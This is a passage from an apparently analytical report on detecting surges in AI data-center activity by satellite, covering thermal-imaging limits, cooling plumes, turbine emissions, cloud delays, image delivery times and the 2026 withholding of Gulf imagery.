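If the air temperature, the wind and the atmosphere each add an error of 1 degree, and each of 490 pixels has sensor noise of 0.5 degrees, the total error is 1.7 degrees, with almost none of it from sensor noise. The most favorable site-wide change in the table was 2.5 degrees. An unchanged site would look at least that much too warm by chance on about one night in fourteen.

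The analyst can do better by comparing objects within the same image. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, point out that the difference between an object and its surroundings is usually more useful than its absolute temperature. Much of the atmospheric error is the same for both and cancels out. For example, *HeatMat* (2026), a simulation of heat in cities, produced a pattern of warm and cool areas in Detroit that resembled a Landsat image, but the absolute temperatures were shifted, which the paper attributes to missing corrections in the Landsat data. If comparison with a nearby parking lot left an error of only 1 degree, a change of 2.5 degrees would be worth investigating.

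In daytime, heating from the sun obscures these differences. A casing that absorbs 450 watts of sunlight per square meter, and loses 20 watts per square meter to the breeze for each degree it is warmer than the air, would settle about 22 degrees above the air temperature. A small cloud passing a few minutes before the image is taken could change the casing's temperature by more than the dash does. The best time for an image is therefore late at night, after concrete and asphalt have released most of the day's heat.

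Bare metal is hard to measure at any hour because it emits little infrared radiation and reflects the cold sky. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* shows images from a test flight of SatVu's camera in which the dark shapes near a dock in Birkenhead, England, are probably metal-roofed buildings that look colder than they are. If a surface emits only 30 percent as much as an ideal radiator, its apparent temperature would also change less than a third as much as its actual temperature. Repainting a row of chillers, or letting dust build up on them, could look like a change in load.

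None of this helps if the chips were already at full load before the dash.

### The thermal satellites

Thermal images are coarser than daylight ones because infrared wavelengths are longer. Zhang and von Hippel calculate that, at the wavelengths where warm objects radiate most, a camera needs an aperture 20 times as wide to match the sharpness of one using visible light. SatVu's satellites partly reduce this problem by using shorter infrared wavelengths, between about 3.7 and 5 micrometers. Objects at room temperature give off much less radiation at these wavelengths, but the amount rises faster as they warm. One degree Celsius adds about 3.6 percent at 4.5 micrometers, compared with 1.6 percent at 10.

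| Sensor | Pixel width | Sensitivity | Revisit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | 0.5 °C (assumed above) | Advertised as daily |
| HotSat-3 | 3.5 m | As HotSat-2 (assumed) | Would roughly double the chances |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | About 0.1 °C | 8 days for the pair |
| ECOSTRESS, on the International Space Station | About 70 m | About 0.1 °C | Every few days, at changing hours |

NASA's Landsat and ECOSTRESS instruments provide free images and are sensitive enough to heat, but each pixel averages a few warm chillers with a large area of roof and ground. Landsat also normally passes in midmorning, when the sun is already warming the site.

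HotSat-2 began commercial service on June 29, 2026. *SatVu*, UP42's marketplace listing for the satellite's images, gives a "daily" revisit with the camera tilted by up to 45 degrees. The formula used earlier for daylight satellites also gives about one pass a day at 40 degrees north, but half of those passes are in daylight, so the analyst would get a night pass about every two days. If the camera tilted no more than 30 degrees, that would become every three to four days. At 45 degrees, a pixel that is 3.5 meters wide when the camera points straight down covers about 5 by 8 meters, which makes individual chillers even harder to tell apart.

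A new image costs at least €1,137 and covers 4.5 by 3.5 kilometers. An archived one costs half as much, but the archive on UP42 begins in 2026, so few sites will have a full year of thermal images as a baseline.

More thermal satellites are coming, but those still being planned can't help an analyst facing a dash tomorrow. *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (SatNews, 2026) reported the first images from HotSat-3 in December. SatVu told customers in June that it wanted 10 or more satellites within two to three years, enough to observe important sites up to 20 times a day. Hydrosat, a competitor, is planning a constellation called Osiris, and its Nyktòs program will develop sharper thermal imaging for governments (Faleti, 2026, *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs*).

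### The images of Rockdale and Abilene

The best-known thermal satellite image of a data center is of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The image was at least two years old when SatVu (2025) released it on December 16, 2025, and said that it revealed "near-real-time activity". Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported that the image came from HotSat-1, which stopped working in December 2023. SatVu did not name the mine, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale is home to the Riot Platforms mine, which consumes 700 megawatts, more than twice the capacity of the example site.

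The image shows that chillers, transformers and electrical yards differ in temperature. SatVu concludes that some parts of the site were active and others dormant, which is plausible because the table above suggests that a running chiller should stand out from an idle one. The company also says that heat patterns reveal how energy use shifts over time, which a single image cannot show. In the release, SatVu did not compare the temperatures with the mine's electricity use at that moment, which would have tested whether they indicate load. Thermal images show the temperature of a structure's outer surface, although SatVu's vice president for business development told Payload that they show "what is happening underneath the structure".

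UP42's listing includes a sample HotSat-2 image captioned only as a data center in Abilene, Texas, with no date or site name. If it shows OpenAI's Stargate campus, HotSat-2 was launched at a good time to test the method. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) described buildings 5 to 8 as roofed but not confirmed to be operating, and estimated the site's IT power at 421 megawatts. By November 1, Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 824 megawatts. Dated thermal images from those months could show whether the cooling equipment warmed up one building at a time, and whether that matched other evidence.

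SatVu says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its images can reveal that a data center has started up days or weeks before the operator announces it. Its first HotSat-2 images offer some support. In SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), a Cuban refinery appears active on April 25, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. But SatVu published the image on May 7, so there is no public record of anyone concluding this before the announcement. A refinery's activity should also be easier to detect than a data center's, because its furnaces are hundreds of degrees hotter than a chiller.

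Another of these images shows the Gorgon gas plant in Australia, which SatVu describes as running at "50% operational capacity". An analyst would want this kind of estimate for a data center, but SatVu gives no method, margin of error or production figure to check it against. Gorgon has three production lines, so SatVu must have done more than count the hot ones to arrive at 50%.

### "Regardless of weather"

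Thermal cameras work day and night but not through cloud, although SatVu's article on data centers also advertises monitoring that works "24/7, regardless of weather". Cloud droplets absorb infrared radiation and emit their own, so a thermal image of an overcast site shows the temperature of the cloud top.

The terms on UP42 reflect this. A customer placing a standard order can set a limit on cloud cover, but no lower than 25 percent. High-priority orders have no limit, so the customer may have to accept an image that is entirely cloud. SatVu's claim that its cameras can see through smoke from a refinery fire is more plausible, because smoke particles are usually much smaller than the wavelengths the cameras use.

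Thin cloud can be more misleading than thick cloud. It may let through enough radiation for the buildings to be recognizable while lowering their apparent temperature by several degrees, which could completely hide a rise in activity. If thin cloud was present in the baseline images but absent later, the site could seem to have become busier.

### What uranium plants showed

Arms-control researchers tried something similar with gaseous-diffusion plants, which enrich uranium and use enormous amounts of electricity. Zhang and von Hippel report that more than 90 percent of that electricity becomes heat, which the plants release through cooling towers or into a nearby body of water. They found that Landsat-5, with thermal pixels 120 meters wide, could detect the warm roofs of large operating plants.

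Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites*, studied archived images of the Portsmouth plant in Ohio. He concluded that for most of the year, in clear weather, such a plant could very likely be recognized as operating. He also compared the roofs of neighboring process buildings to see whether the shutdown of one would be noticeable. He found that it might be, but the data were too uncertain to be sure.

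The buildings at Portsmouth were in some ways easier targets than a data center. Each of the three main roofs was warm and covered 11 to 13 hectares, or about eight or nine Landsat-5 pixels. A plant with Portsmouth's capacity needs roughly 2 gigawatts, so shutting down one of its three buildings would probably be a larger change than 75 megawatts. Yet it was doubtful whether Landsat-5 images could show even that. A data hall's insulated roof would reveal less, although HotSat's pixels are over a thousand times smaller in area.

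Bernstein also warned that the method was vulnerable to countermeasures and too weak to rely on alone. A rival who knew about the satellites could speed up every fan as the dash began, so that the chillers got no warmer, or use electric heaters to hold the site's load steady all year. Bernstein thought thermal images could help inspectors decide when to visit. An analyst without access to the site could use them to decide when to look for other evidence, such as intercepted communications.

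The precedent is most encouraging for an idle hall. It resembles Bernstein's single building, but the sensors are much sharper now.

### Vapor from cooling towers

A site with cooling towers loses most of its heat by evaporating water. If evaporation carries away 60 of the additional 75 megawatts, the towers release about 24 more kilograms of vapor a second, or 2,100 metric tons a day. The vapor is invisible, but some of it condenses into a white plume when it meets colder air, and ordinary daylight cameras can photograph the plume.

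Zhang and von Hippel used declassified spy-satellite images to show that 1-meter pixels are sharp enough to detect plumes from large towers. Analysts still use the method. In July, Kobayashi (2026) judged in *Satellite Image Analysis* that a Chinese plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel had probably started operating, partly because satellite images had shown periodic steam since January. As with the warm roofs, the question was whether the plant was running at all.

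Estimating how hard a plant is running takes more data. Climate TRACE, a coalition that tracks greenhouse gas emissions, and one of its members, the nonprofit WattTime, have trained software to do this for power plants, using satellite images of plants whose output at the time was recorded. The software then estimates the output of other plants from their plumes. It works best on plants with tall cooling towers or wet scrubbers, which make large plumes. The coalition is mainly interested in emissions over months or years, so errors in single images can partly cancel out.

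An analyst watching a dash doesn't have that advantage. The dash takes the example site from 70 to 95 percent of its capacity, and this 25-point change would barely exceed the typical error on one image if that error were 20 points. Few data centers publish their hourly load, so there is also little data to train the software on. Their towers use fans and are much smaller than a power plant's, so their plumes are fainter and disperse sooner.

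Humidity affects a plume more than load does. In a simple mixing calculation where saturated air leaves the towers at 25 degrees and the outside air is at 5 degrees and 50 percent relative humidity, the plume disappears once each cubic meter of exhaust has mixed with about 1.4 cubic meters of outside air. At 90 percent, it takes about 10 cubic meters, seven times as much. By comparison, the dash adds only about a third more exhaust. On a hot, dry afternoon there may be no plume at any load, and a site with air-cooled chillers never has one.

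### Exhaust from gas turbines

If the rival generates extra power on site, the turbines may be the clearest thermal sign. The thermal camera flown over Colossus in April 2025 could tell running turbines from idle ones, and a satellite could plausibly do the same. At 4.6 micrometers, a surface at 500 degrees Celsius gives off about 900 times as much radiation as one at 15 degrees. If the hot interior of an exhaust stack filled 1 percent of a HotSat pixel, the pixel would be about ten times as bright as its neighbors.

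This gives the number of turbines running, and multiplying by their rated power gives the most they could be supplying, but not the load on each one. Heat measurements are more precise for gas flares, because the heat a flare radiates is closely tied to the gas it burns. In a poster for HAQAST, a NASA program on air quality and health, Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway describe VIIRS Nightfire, a system that monitors over 20,000 hot sites every night. It estimated the flow of flared gas at a Texas gas terminal from 2012 to 2021. Friedland and Holloway also used Landsat 8 to observe a data center in Atlanta, which was warmer than its surroundings between January and June 2022. They did not compare its temperature with its load, and a large roof in the sun would often be warmer than its surroundings anyway.

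Turbines also emit nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can measure from the sunlight it absorbs. Researchers use this to estimate emissions from large power plants. Europe's Sentinel-5P satellite maps the gas once a day, in pixels of about 3.5 by 5.5 kilometers. For a plume that spreads across one pixel:

Added nitrogen dioxide per square meter = emission rate ÷ (wind speed × pixel width)

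To supply the extra 75 megawatts, turbines without pollution controls would release about 32 grams of nitrogen oxides a second if they turn a third of their fuel's energy into electricity and emit 0.14 grams per megajoule of fuel. If 70 percent of that is nitrogen dioxide, the wind blows at 5 meters a second and the pixel is 5 kilometers wide, the satellite would measure about 0.9 milligrams more nitrogen dioxide above each square meter. Random error in a single reading might be 0.5 milligrams, so a rise could show up within a few clear days at a remote site. Near a city, traffic and other power plants can add several milligrams, and the amount varies from day to day.

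Catalytic controls that removed 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides would cut the signal to about 0.09 milligrams, far below the noise. If the site draws its extra power from the grid, the exhaust comes from power plants that may be hundreds of kilometers away, and their output also depends on other customers' demand.

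## How long cloud and darkness delay a usable image

Cloud may block a daylight or thermal camera's view of the site when a satellite passes, so not every pass produces a usable image. To estimate the wait for a usable image from the revisit interval, the analyst needs to know how often the sky is clear.

Suppose a satellite passes once a day, the sky is clear on a fraction q of its passes, and one day's weather has no connection with the next. Counting from just after a pass:

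Average wait = 1 ÷ q days

Chance of no clear image in n days = (1 − q)^n

If each daily pass has a 40 percent chance of giving a clear image (q = 0.4), the average wait after a pass is 2.5 days, and the chance of five days without a clear image is about 8 percent. For a change that happens at a random moment, the average wait is 2 days, because the next pass is on average half a day away instead of a full day. Without cloud, the average wait for such a change would be half a day.

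### Cloudy days come in runs

A slow weather front or a damp winter air mass can cover a site for most of a week, so a cloudy day makes another one more likely. If r is the chance that a clear day follows a cloudy one:

Average wait = 1 + (1 − q) ÷ r days

The next pass comes after 1 day. It is cloudy with probability 1 − q, and the sky then takes another 1 ÷ r days on average to clear. If q is still 0.4 but r is only 0.25, the average wait is 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4 days. The year has as many clear days as before, but the chance of five days without a clear image rises from 8 to 19 percent.

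The 0.25 is an assumption. For a real site, the analyst can work out r from a few years of archived weather-satellite images, ideally while compiling the baseline.

Clustering of cloudy days lengthens the average wait for the first clear image, but not the further wait for a second, which the analyst will often want as confirmation. Clear days also cluster, and with these numbers the day after a clear day is clear 62.5 percent of the time. The average gap between clear days is still 2.5 days, because 40 percent of all days are clear.

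If a rival uses weather forecasts to bring in turbines when it knows the next day's satellite pass will be cloudy, the average wait for a usable image rises from 3.4 to 5 days.

### Several passes under the same cloud

Adding satellites helps less than one might expect, because many of them pass over at about the same time. Landsat 8 crosses the equator at about 10:00 a.m. and the Sentinel-2 satellites at 10:30, according to *A Global Analysis of Sentinel-2A, Sentinel-2B and Landsat-8 Data Revisit Intervals*. The busiest times that Roy and colleagues measured for PlanetScope fall within the same half hour. A cloud bank that hides the site from one of these satellites will probably hide it from the rest.

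Spreading the passes over the day helps only if the sky changes during the day. Memphis averaged 118 clear days a year, 96 partly cloudy and 151 cloudy, according to NOAA's *Comparative Climatic Data For the United States Through 2015*. Weather observers classed a day as clear if clouds covered at most three tenths of the sky, and as cloudy if they covered at least eight tenths.

As a simplification, suppose every pass succeeds on a clear day, every pass fails on a cloudy day, and each pass has an even chance on a partly cloudy day. One pass a day then gives a usable image on 45 percent of days, two well-spaced passes on 52 percent, and six on 58 percent. If the six passes were independent, the figure would be 97 percent. Going from one pass to six shortens the average wait only from 2.2 days to 1.7, even before allowing for runs of cloudy days.

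This is a slight exaggeration, since a cloudy day sometimes has gaps, but the pattern also appears in real images. *Coverage Biases in High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Musienko, Jacquet and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of Sentinel-2 which found that places with more frequent passes did not necessarily get more cloud-free images.

### How many passes survive cloud

Li and Chen (2020), in *Global Revisit Interval Analysis of Landsat-8 -9 and Sentinel-2A -2B Data*, counted the daytime images that Landsat 8 and the two Sentinel-2 satellites took of each place on land in 2018. The average was 141.4, or one every 2.6 days. They then weighted each image by its cloud-free share, so that an image with 40 percent cloud counted as 0.6 of a clear view. This reduced the average to 81.9, or 58 percent of the original count, and lengthened the average gap between views to 4.5 days. At that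 rate, a 28-day period would provide about six clear views instead of 11.

The global average hides large differences. To check their method, Li and Chen looked at how often single points were actually clear in Landsat 8's images:

| Place | Images in 2018 | Clear views | Average gap between clear views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahara, Algeria | 46 | 43 | 8 days |
| Southern Sweden | 44 | 16 | 23 days |
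| Amazon forest, Brazil | 23 | 9 | 41 days |

The method had predicted 19 clear views for Sweden, slightly more than there were. At the Brazilian point, a dash could easily begin and end between two clear views.

The 2017 revisit study cites an earlier finding that cloud obscured 36 percent of Landsat 8 observations of the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii over one year, and cirrus another 7 percent. Cirrus is thin, high ice cloud, and analysts can often still count turbines through it in a daylight image.

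Satellites can pass over a place often but rarely get a clear view of it. *Can time-series of Landsat data be used to map the onset*, a study of plant growth on the Arctic islands of Svalbard, had 117 Landsat 8 images from May to September 2014. Only 17 showed any cloud-free ground in the valley under study, and the average gap between those was 7.4 days. The cloud percentage listed for a whole image often differed substantially from the percentage over the valley. An analyst should therefore check images that the catalog lists as mostly cloudy, because a data center is small enough to be visible through a gap in the clouds.

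### Four data center climates

Abilene and Memphis have two of the best-known American AI sites. Zhangbei, on the dry plateau northwest of Beijing, and Gui'an, in the damp hills of Guizhou province, are two of China's data center hubs. Weather stations in both countries have recorded the percentage of possible sunshine, which is the share of time between sunrise and sunset when the sun shone. This roughly approximates q, because a camera needs a clear line to the ground much as sunlight does.

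| Site | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Cloudiest month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 65% | 71% | 77% | 67% | January, 63% |
| Memphis, Tennessee | 52% | 63% | 74% | 64% | December, 50% |
| Zhangbei, Hebei | 68% | 64% | 57% | 66% | July, 55% |
| Gui'an, Guizhou (measured at nearby Guiyang) | 15% | 23% | 28% | 25% | January, 11% |

The American figures come from the NOAA compilation and mostly date from 1965 to 1983, but they are good enough for comparing places. Memphis is clearest in summer, while Zhangbei gets most of its rain then and is clearest in the cold, dry winter. Gui'an is cloudy all year.

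The next table uses these percentages to estimate the average wait for a usable image after a change that happens at a random moment. Each range runs from the site's clearest season to its cloudiest. The calculation assumes one daylight attempt a day, a thermal pass every second night, and about eight radar passes a day from 20 available ICEYE satellites. It also assumes that cloudy days cluster as in the earlier example, where r was five-eighths of q, and allows for the weather having more time to change between thermal passes than between daylight attempts.

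| Site | Daylight | Thermal, at night | Radar | Chance of a week without a clear daylight image, cloudiest season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 1.0 to 1.4 days | 1.7 to 2.3 days | Under 2 hours | 2% |
| Memphis | 1.1 to 2.0 days | 1.8 to 3.1 days | Under 2 hours | 5% |
| Zhangbei | 1.3 to 1.7 days | 2.1 to 2.8 days | Under 2 hours | 3% |
| Gui'an | 4.6 to 9.6 days | 7 to 14 days | Under 2 hours | 47% |

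At the first three sites, cloud typically adds a day or two, which is tolerable in a 28-day dash. At Gui'an in winter, the average wait for a thermal image is half the dash. In January it is about 20 days, and there is a 13 percent chance that all 28 daylight passes are cloudy. A rival with data centers in several provinces might choose where to run a dash partly based on cloud cover.

Radar would show new turbines at Gui'an within hours, but an analyst would have to wait for a thermal image to tell whether a partly used site there had gone to full load.

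The thermal column assumes that nights are about as cloudy as days. Clear Dark Sky, which publishes cloud forecasts for astronomers, forecast clear skies in Abilene for 59 percent of daytime hours and 62 percent of nighttime hours, which supports the assumption there. Actual cloud cover may differ from the forecasts, and other places may differ from Abilene.

All the estimated daylight and thermal waits are probably somewhat too short, because a sunshine recorder can register sun through thin cloud and measures only one point, while the analyst needs a view of the whole site. At Abilene the sun shines for 69 percent of the possible time over the year, but NOAA lists only 149 days, or 41 percent, as clear. For winter in Memphis, estimating q from the middle of each cloud class gives 38 percent instead of 52, which raises the average wait for a daylight image from 2.0 days to 3.1.

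### Short days and low sun

Winter darkness stops the mid-morning satellites from taking images only in the far north and south. Li and Chen found that Landsat 8 took no images above 66.7 degrees north in December 2018. PlanetScope needs a higher sun, so its winter gap reaches farther south. All four sites in the tables have daylight at 10:30 every day of the year.

Satellites that pass at changing hours lose more passes to darkness, especially in winter. At 40 degrees north, the day lasts about 15 hours in late June and 9 hours 20 minutes in late December. If passes fall at random hours, 62 percent are in daylight in June but only 39 percent in December. Fleets in 45-degree orbits that need daylight therefore provide fewer usable passes in winter, when Memphis also has the most cloud.

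Low sun also makes usable images harder to read. At 10:30 solar time at 40 degrees north, a data hall 15 meters tall casts a shadow about 7 meters long in late June and 35 meters long in late December. The winter shadow can cover a whole row of generators. The generators are still visible in a good image, but with less contrast, so an analyst might miss a new one.

### Pictures taken at night

Some optical satellites can also take images at night. BlackSky's customers can order daytime, twilight and nighttime images from its Gen-3 satellites, according to Ex Terra JSC's *Gen-3 General Availability Opened by BlackSky*. The announcement gives a resolution of 35 centimeters, with no separate figure for night images.

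These cameras need light from the site itself. Floodlights in a parking lot might provide 20 lux, about 1/5,000 as much as direct sun, so the image will be grainier or need a longer exposure. An analyst might see vehicles under the lamps, lit loading docks and perhaps crews' work lights. Turbines in an unlit corner of the yard would probably not appear, and a rival could turn the lights off. Cloud blocks the view at night as it does by day.

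Night images are most useful for detecting changes in staffing. Twenty extra cars are hard to notice at noon in a lot that holds hundreds, but much easier to notice at 2 a.m. if only 15 are normally there. A night pass can also photograph a change that happens just after sunset, without waiting until morning. But night images would need a separate baseline, built from a series of earlier night images.

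Night-light sensors cover far more ground in much less detail. The best known is on American weather satellites that pass at about 1:30 a.m. and map city lights every night. Its pixels are about 750 meters wide, so a large campus fills only one or a few of them. It might show that crews had started working under floodlights at a remote, previously dark site, but it can't show a 75-megawatt rise in computing, which adds no visible light. Moonlight and fresh snow also change a pixel's brightness.

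### Changes that last and changes that don't

Cloud and darkness delay the discovery of a lasting change, but they can hide a brief one completely. Turbines, chillers, barriers and missile launchers usually stay in place for weeks. If crews install them on a cloudy evening, the equipment will still be there when the sky clears, so its discovery is delayed only by the wait shown in the table.

The extra heat from a busier site also lasts day and night, whether it comes from one previously idle hall or the whole campus. Waiting for the late-night passes that best suit a thermal satellite therefore doesn't mean missing the heat. Cooling towers release vapor continuously too, but the plume is largest in cold, damp air, when cloud is most likely to cover it.

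Cloud can hide a delivery entirely, because the trucks may leave before the sky clears. In the earlier example of chip deliveries, one clear image a day would show trucks at the dock on about seven of the 14 days. In a Memphis winter this falls to about four days, and at Gui'an to about one. If each day's weather were independent, an analyst relying on daylight images of Gui'an would have a 32 percent chance of never seeing a truck. Runs of cloudy days would raise that chance. The rival could make detection even less likely by unloading at night with the dock lights off, which would leave radar as the only one of these sensors likely to show the trucks.

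## Ordering an image and getting it delivered

Even when a satellite passes over the site in clear daylight, the analyst gets a close-up only if someone ordered it beforehand. After the satellite takes the picture, the data have to reach the ground, be processed into an image and be delivered to the analyst. These steps normally take minutes to hours, but in a conflict the satellite company or its government may withhold the image for weeks.

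### From request to screen

An order for a close-up image goes through eight steps. Most of the times below come from companies that sell images, but those for the feasibility check, the collection and the final copy are estimates.

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility check | The operator works out when a satellite will pass at an acceptable angle | Minutes if software does it |
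| Priority | The order competes with others in the same region | None for a reserved pass, up to weeks for a flexible order |
| Upload | An antenna sends the command to the satellite | At best, the order can come 30 minutes before the pass |
| Collection | The satellite takes the picture | Seconds |
| Downlink | The satellite sends the raw data to an antenna | Minutes to hours, including the wait for an antenna |
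| Transfer | The data travel from the antenna to a processing center | 15 to 30 minutes |
| Processing | Software turns the data into an image | Minutes to about two hours, longer for corrected versions |
| Delivery | The customer copies the image to its own computers | Seconds to many minutes |

Competition from other customers can delay an image by more than all the other steps together. Planet's *SkySat* documentation lists a capacity of 4,000 square kilometers a day for its 15 SkySat satellites. If that figure covers the whole fleet, it allows 160 images of 5 by 5 kilometers a day, and photographing the 75 campuses in Epoch AI's record daily would use almost half of them. A large enough customer can also leave no capacity for anyone else. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, only one commercial satellite could take sharp images of the country, and the Pentagon bought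 all its available tasking, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026).

After a satellite takes the picture, the longest wait is often for it to come within range of a ground antenna. At an altitude of 500 kilometers, it can reach one up to about 2,000 kilometers away. Satellites in near-polar orbits pass the Arctic on every orbit. If the operator's only antenna is there, a satellite that photographs the example site, at 40 degrees north, while flying south needs nearly 80 minutes to come back within range, because it has just left the Arctic. A second antenna in Antarctica would shorten the wait to about half an hour. With an antenna in a friendly country near the rival, the satellite could start sending the image almost at once.

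Vantor's *Real-time Geospatial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a 500-mile difference in antenna location can change the delivery time by more than 20 minutes. A satellite covers that distance in about two minutes, so the rest of the difference presumably comes from missing one antenna and waiting for the next, or from slower networks on the ground.

The data then go to a processing center, often hundreds or thousands of miles away, where urgent images wait in a queue behind all the others. In its tests, Vantor avoided both delays by processing the data at the receiving station and giving urgent orders a separate queue.

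Planet's first version of a SkySat image is typically ready two hours after capture. It is black and white, and Planet has not yet corrected it for terrain or sharpened it by combining several exposures. An analyst could count turbines in it, but would have to correct it or wait for a later version before comparing it closely with the baseline.

The final download is quick on a good connection. A black-and-white image covering 5 by 5 kilometers with 30-centimeter pixels is about 560 megabytes at two bytes per pixel, which takes about seven minutes at 10 megabits a second.

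### What counts as delivery

Vendors start and stop measuring delivery time at different points, so their times are hard to compare. All the figures below are the vendors' own.

| Service | Time | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vantor, ordinary cloud delivery | 90 minutes or more | Collection | The image arrives through the cloud |
| Vantor, new system in tests | 11 to 15 minutes | Collection | The image is on a server near the customer |
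| Vantor, Direct Access | 15 to 20 minutes | Order | The customer has processed the image at its own antenna |
| European Space Imaging | 15 minutes | Collection | The customer receives the image |
| Planet SkySat | About 2 hours | Collection | The uncorrected image is ready to download |

SpaceNews' *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes* gives the Direct Access figure, which seems to be the most complete because it measures time from the order. But it can hold only when a satellite is about to pass within reach of both the site and the antenna. The trade body BARSC reports European Space Imaging's figure and the 30-minute deadline for orders. European Space Imaging's figure is not independent of Vantor's, because the close-ups come from Vantor's satellites.

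BlackSky has reported delivering images in under 40 minutes, which falls between the times for Vantor's ordinary service and Vantor's tests. The fastest figure comes from Satellogic, another imaging company. Its chief executive told SpaceNews that a test with two linked satellites delivered data "within a couple of minutes of capture".

Vantor complains that some competitors measure delivery time only until the image reaches online storage, which leaves out the customer's own download. The complaint is fair, but Vantor sells the faster service and has an interest in making ordinary delivery look slow.

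### When minutes matter

Cutting delivery from 90 minutes to 11 saves 79 minutes, or about 0.2 percent of a 28-day dash. The average wait for a daily pass over the example site is 12 hours, and cloud can add days. Two years ago, government customers wanted images within 60 to 90 minutes, and SpaceNews reports that they now ask for less than 20 or even 10. They want this speed mainly for targets that move, and a row of turbines in a yard will still be there the next day.

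Planet's chief space officer, James Mason, told SpaceNews that cost and complexity rise as delivery gets faster, so whether faster delivery is worthwhile depends on who will pay for it and who can act on the data. An analyst who needs 24 hours to reach a judgment gains almost nothing from getting the image an hour earlier.

Faster delivery does matter when it lets the analyst use an earlier pass. In the earlier tip-and-cue example, the 10:15 survey image arrived too late for a close-up that day, so the close-up was taken 39 hours after the turbines appeared. With delivery in 15 minutes and an hour for comparison, the analyst could order a close-up by 11:30. If a satellite passed at 1:30 that afternoon, it would photograph the turbines about 18 hours after they appeared. Faster delivery could also let the analyst get a second picture of trucks at the dock before they left. An analyst with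 a standing order for daily close-ups needs fast delivery less.

### The images Planet withheld in 2026

All these times assume the company is willing to deliver the image. That willingness can change quickly, as it did during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026.

On March 6, Planet announced that it would hold back new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones for 96 hours. AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026) notes that the hold did not cover Iran itself. Planet exempted authorized government users. The company said it wanted to stop adversaries from endangering allied personnel and civilians.

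Within a few days, Planet lengthened the hold to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and nearby allied bases. It had consulted experts inside and outside government but did not say whether officials had requested the change, according to AFP's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026). Customers normally got these images a few hours after the satellites took them.

On April 4, Planet made the hold indefinite, telling customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures of the region (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). The policy covered images from March 9 onward, and Planet expected it to last until the war ended. Planet would still release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Vantor said that the government had not contacted it, but that it was already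 limiting who could order or buy images of parts of the Middle East under its own rules.

The government did not formally order any of this. Every US imaging company needs a federal license, which lets the government order the company to withhold images for national security, a power called "shutter control". CJR reports that the government has never formally used it. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) points out that the US government is these companies' largest customer, so a request may be enough.

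US officials suspected that Iran was using commercial images to choose targets. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any American company, and Iran had other sources. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and doubted that an indefinite delay was needed. If he is right, an analyst cannot assume that a hold will end when its stated purpose no longer requires it.

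*Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that Planet had released about 250,000 of the withheld images by July 5. That was 118 days after March 9, long enough for four 28-day dashes in a row. Access was still only partly restored in late November, when Militarnyi described the restrictions. An October notice from the reseller Apollo Mapping, *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, says that the zones where it could not deliver sharp images had included some places in Europe and North America, well beyond the war, but had since shrunk considerably.

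The United States also asked the European Union to delay its free Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. The Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) granted the request on July 13, seven weeks after it arrived. The coordinates in the decision enclose roughly 105,000 square kilometers of open sea, so the delay affected no data centers. It matters as a precedent because the United States obtained a restriction on images from satellites it does not license.

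### Depending on someone else's satellites

The Gulf states are building large AI data centers, and anyone following the Ajman site through Planet would have faced all three holds. A 96-hour hold uses up 14 percent of a 28-day dash, and a 14-day hold uses up half, before the analyst opens the image.

Private monitors have the fewest alternatives. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that a delay mainly affects how certain his team can be early on. Old images still help identify places and buildings, but they can't show whether anything has changed since a dash began.

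As substitutes, journalists during the war bought close-ups from Airbus and other foreign companies and used the free Sentinel images. The *Washington Post* also used pictures that Iran had published of damaged American bases. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the newspaper located 128 of these pictures and checked 109 against Sentinel-2, whose coarse images were good enough to test the sharp ones. That approach would rarely work for a dash, because a rival is unlikely to publish sharp pictures of a data center it wants to keep quiet about.

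Allied governments have more access in normal times, but they can lose it too. In 2025, after President Trump paused intelligence and aid to Ukraine, the United States temporarily cut off the country's access to unclassified images that the US government had bought. Owning an antenna speeds up delivery more than it reduces dependence on foreign suppliers. European Space Imaging receives and processes images in Germany, but BARSC notes that the sharpest daylight images still come from Vantor, an American company.

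An international body would be in the weakest position if the data center were American, because the US government would also license the companies that supply its images. It might also lose images of a Chinese data center if the US government were preparing to sabotage the site and wanted to hide the preparations. The body would therefore need contracts with companies in several countries, signed and tested before a crisis, and matching baseline images from each company.

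Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped supplying images of certain places, foreign competitors, including Chinese ones, soon offered them. But Chinese companies would be poor suppliers for watching China. Common Space, a nonprofit, wants to launch a satellite for humanitarian groups and journalists that no government could switch off. It still has to raise the money and find a legal home outside US control, according to CJR.

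### What governments have in orbit

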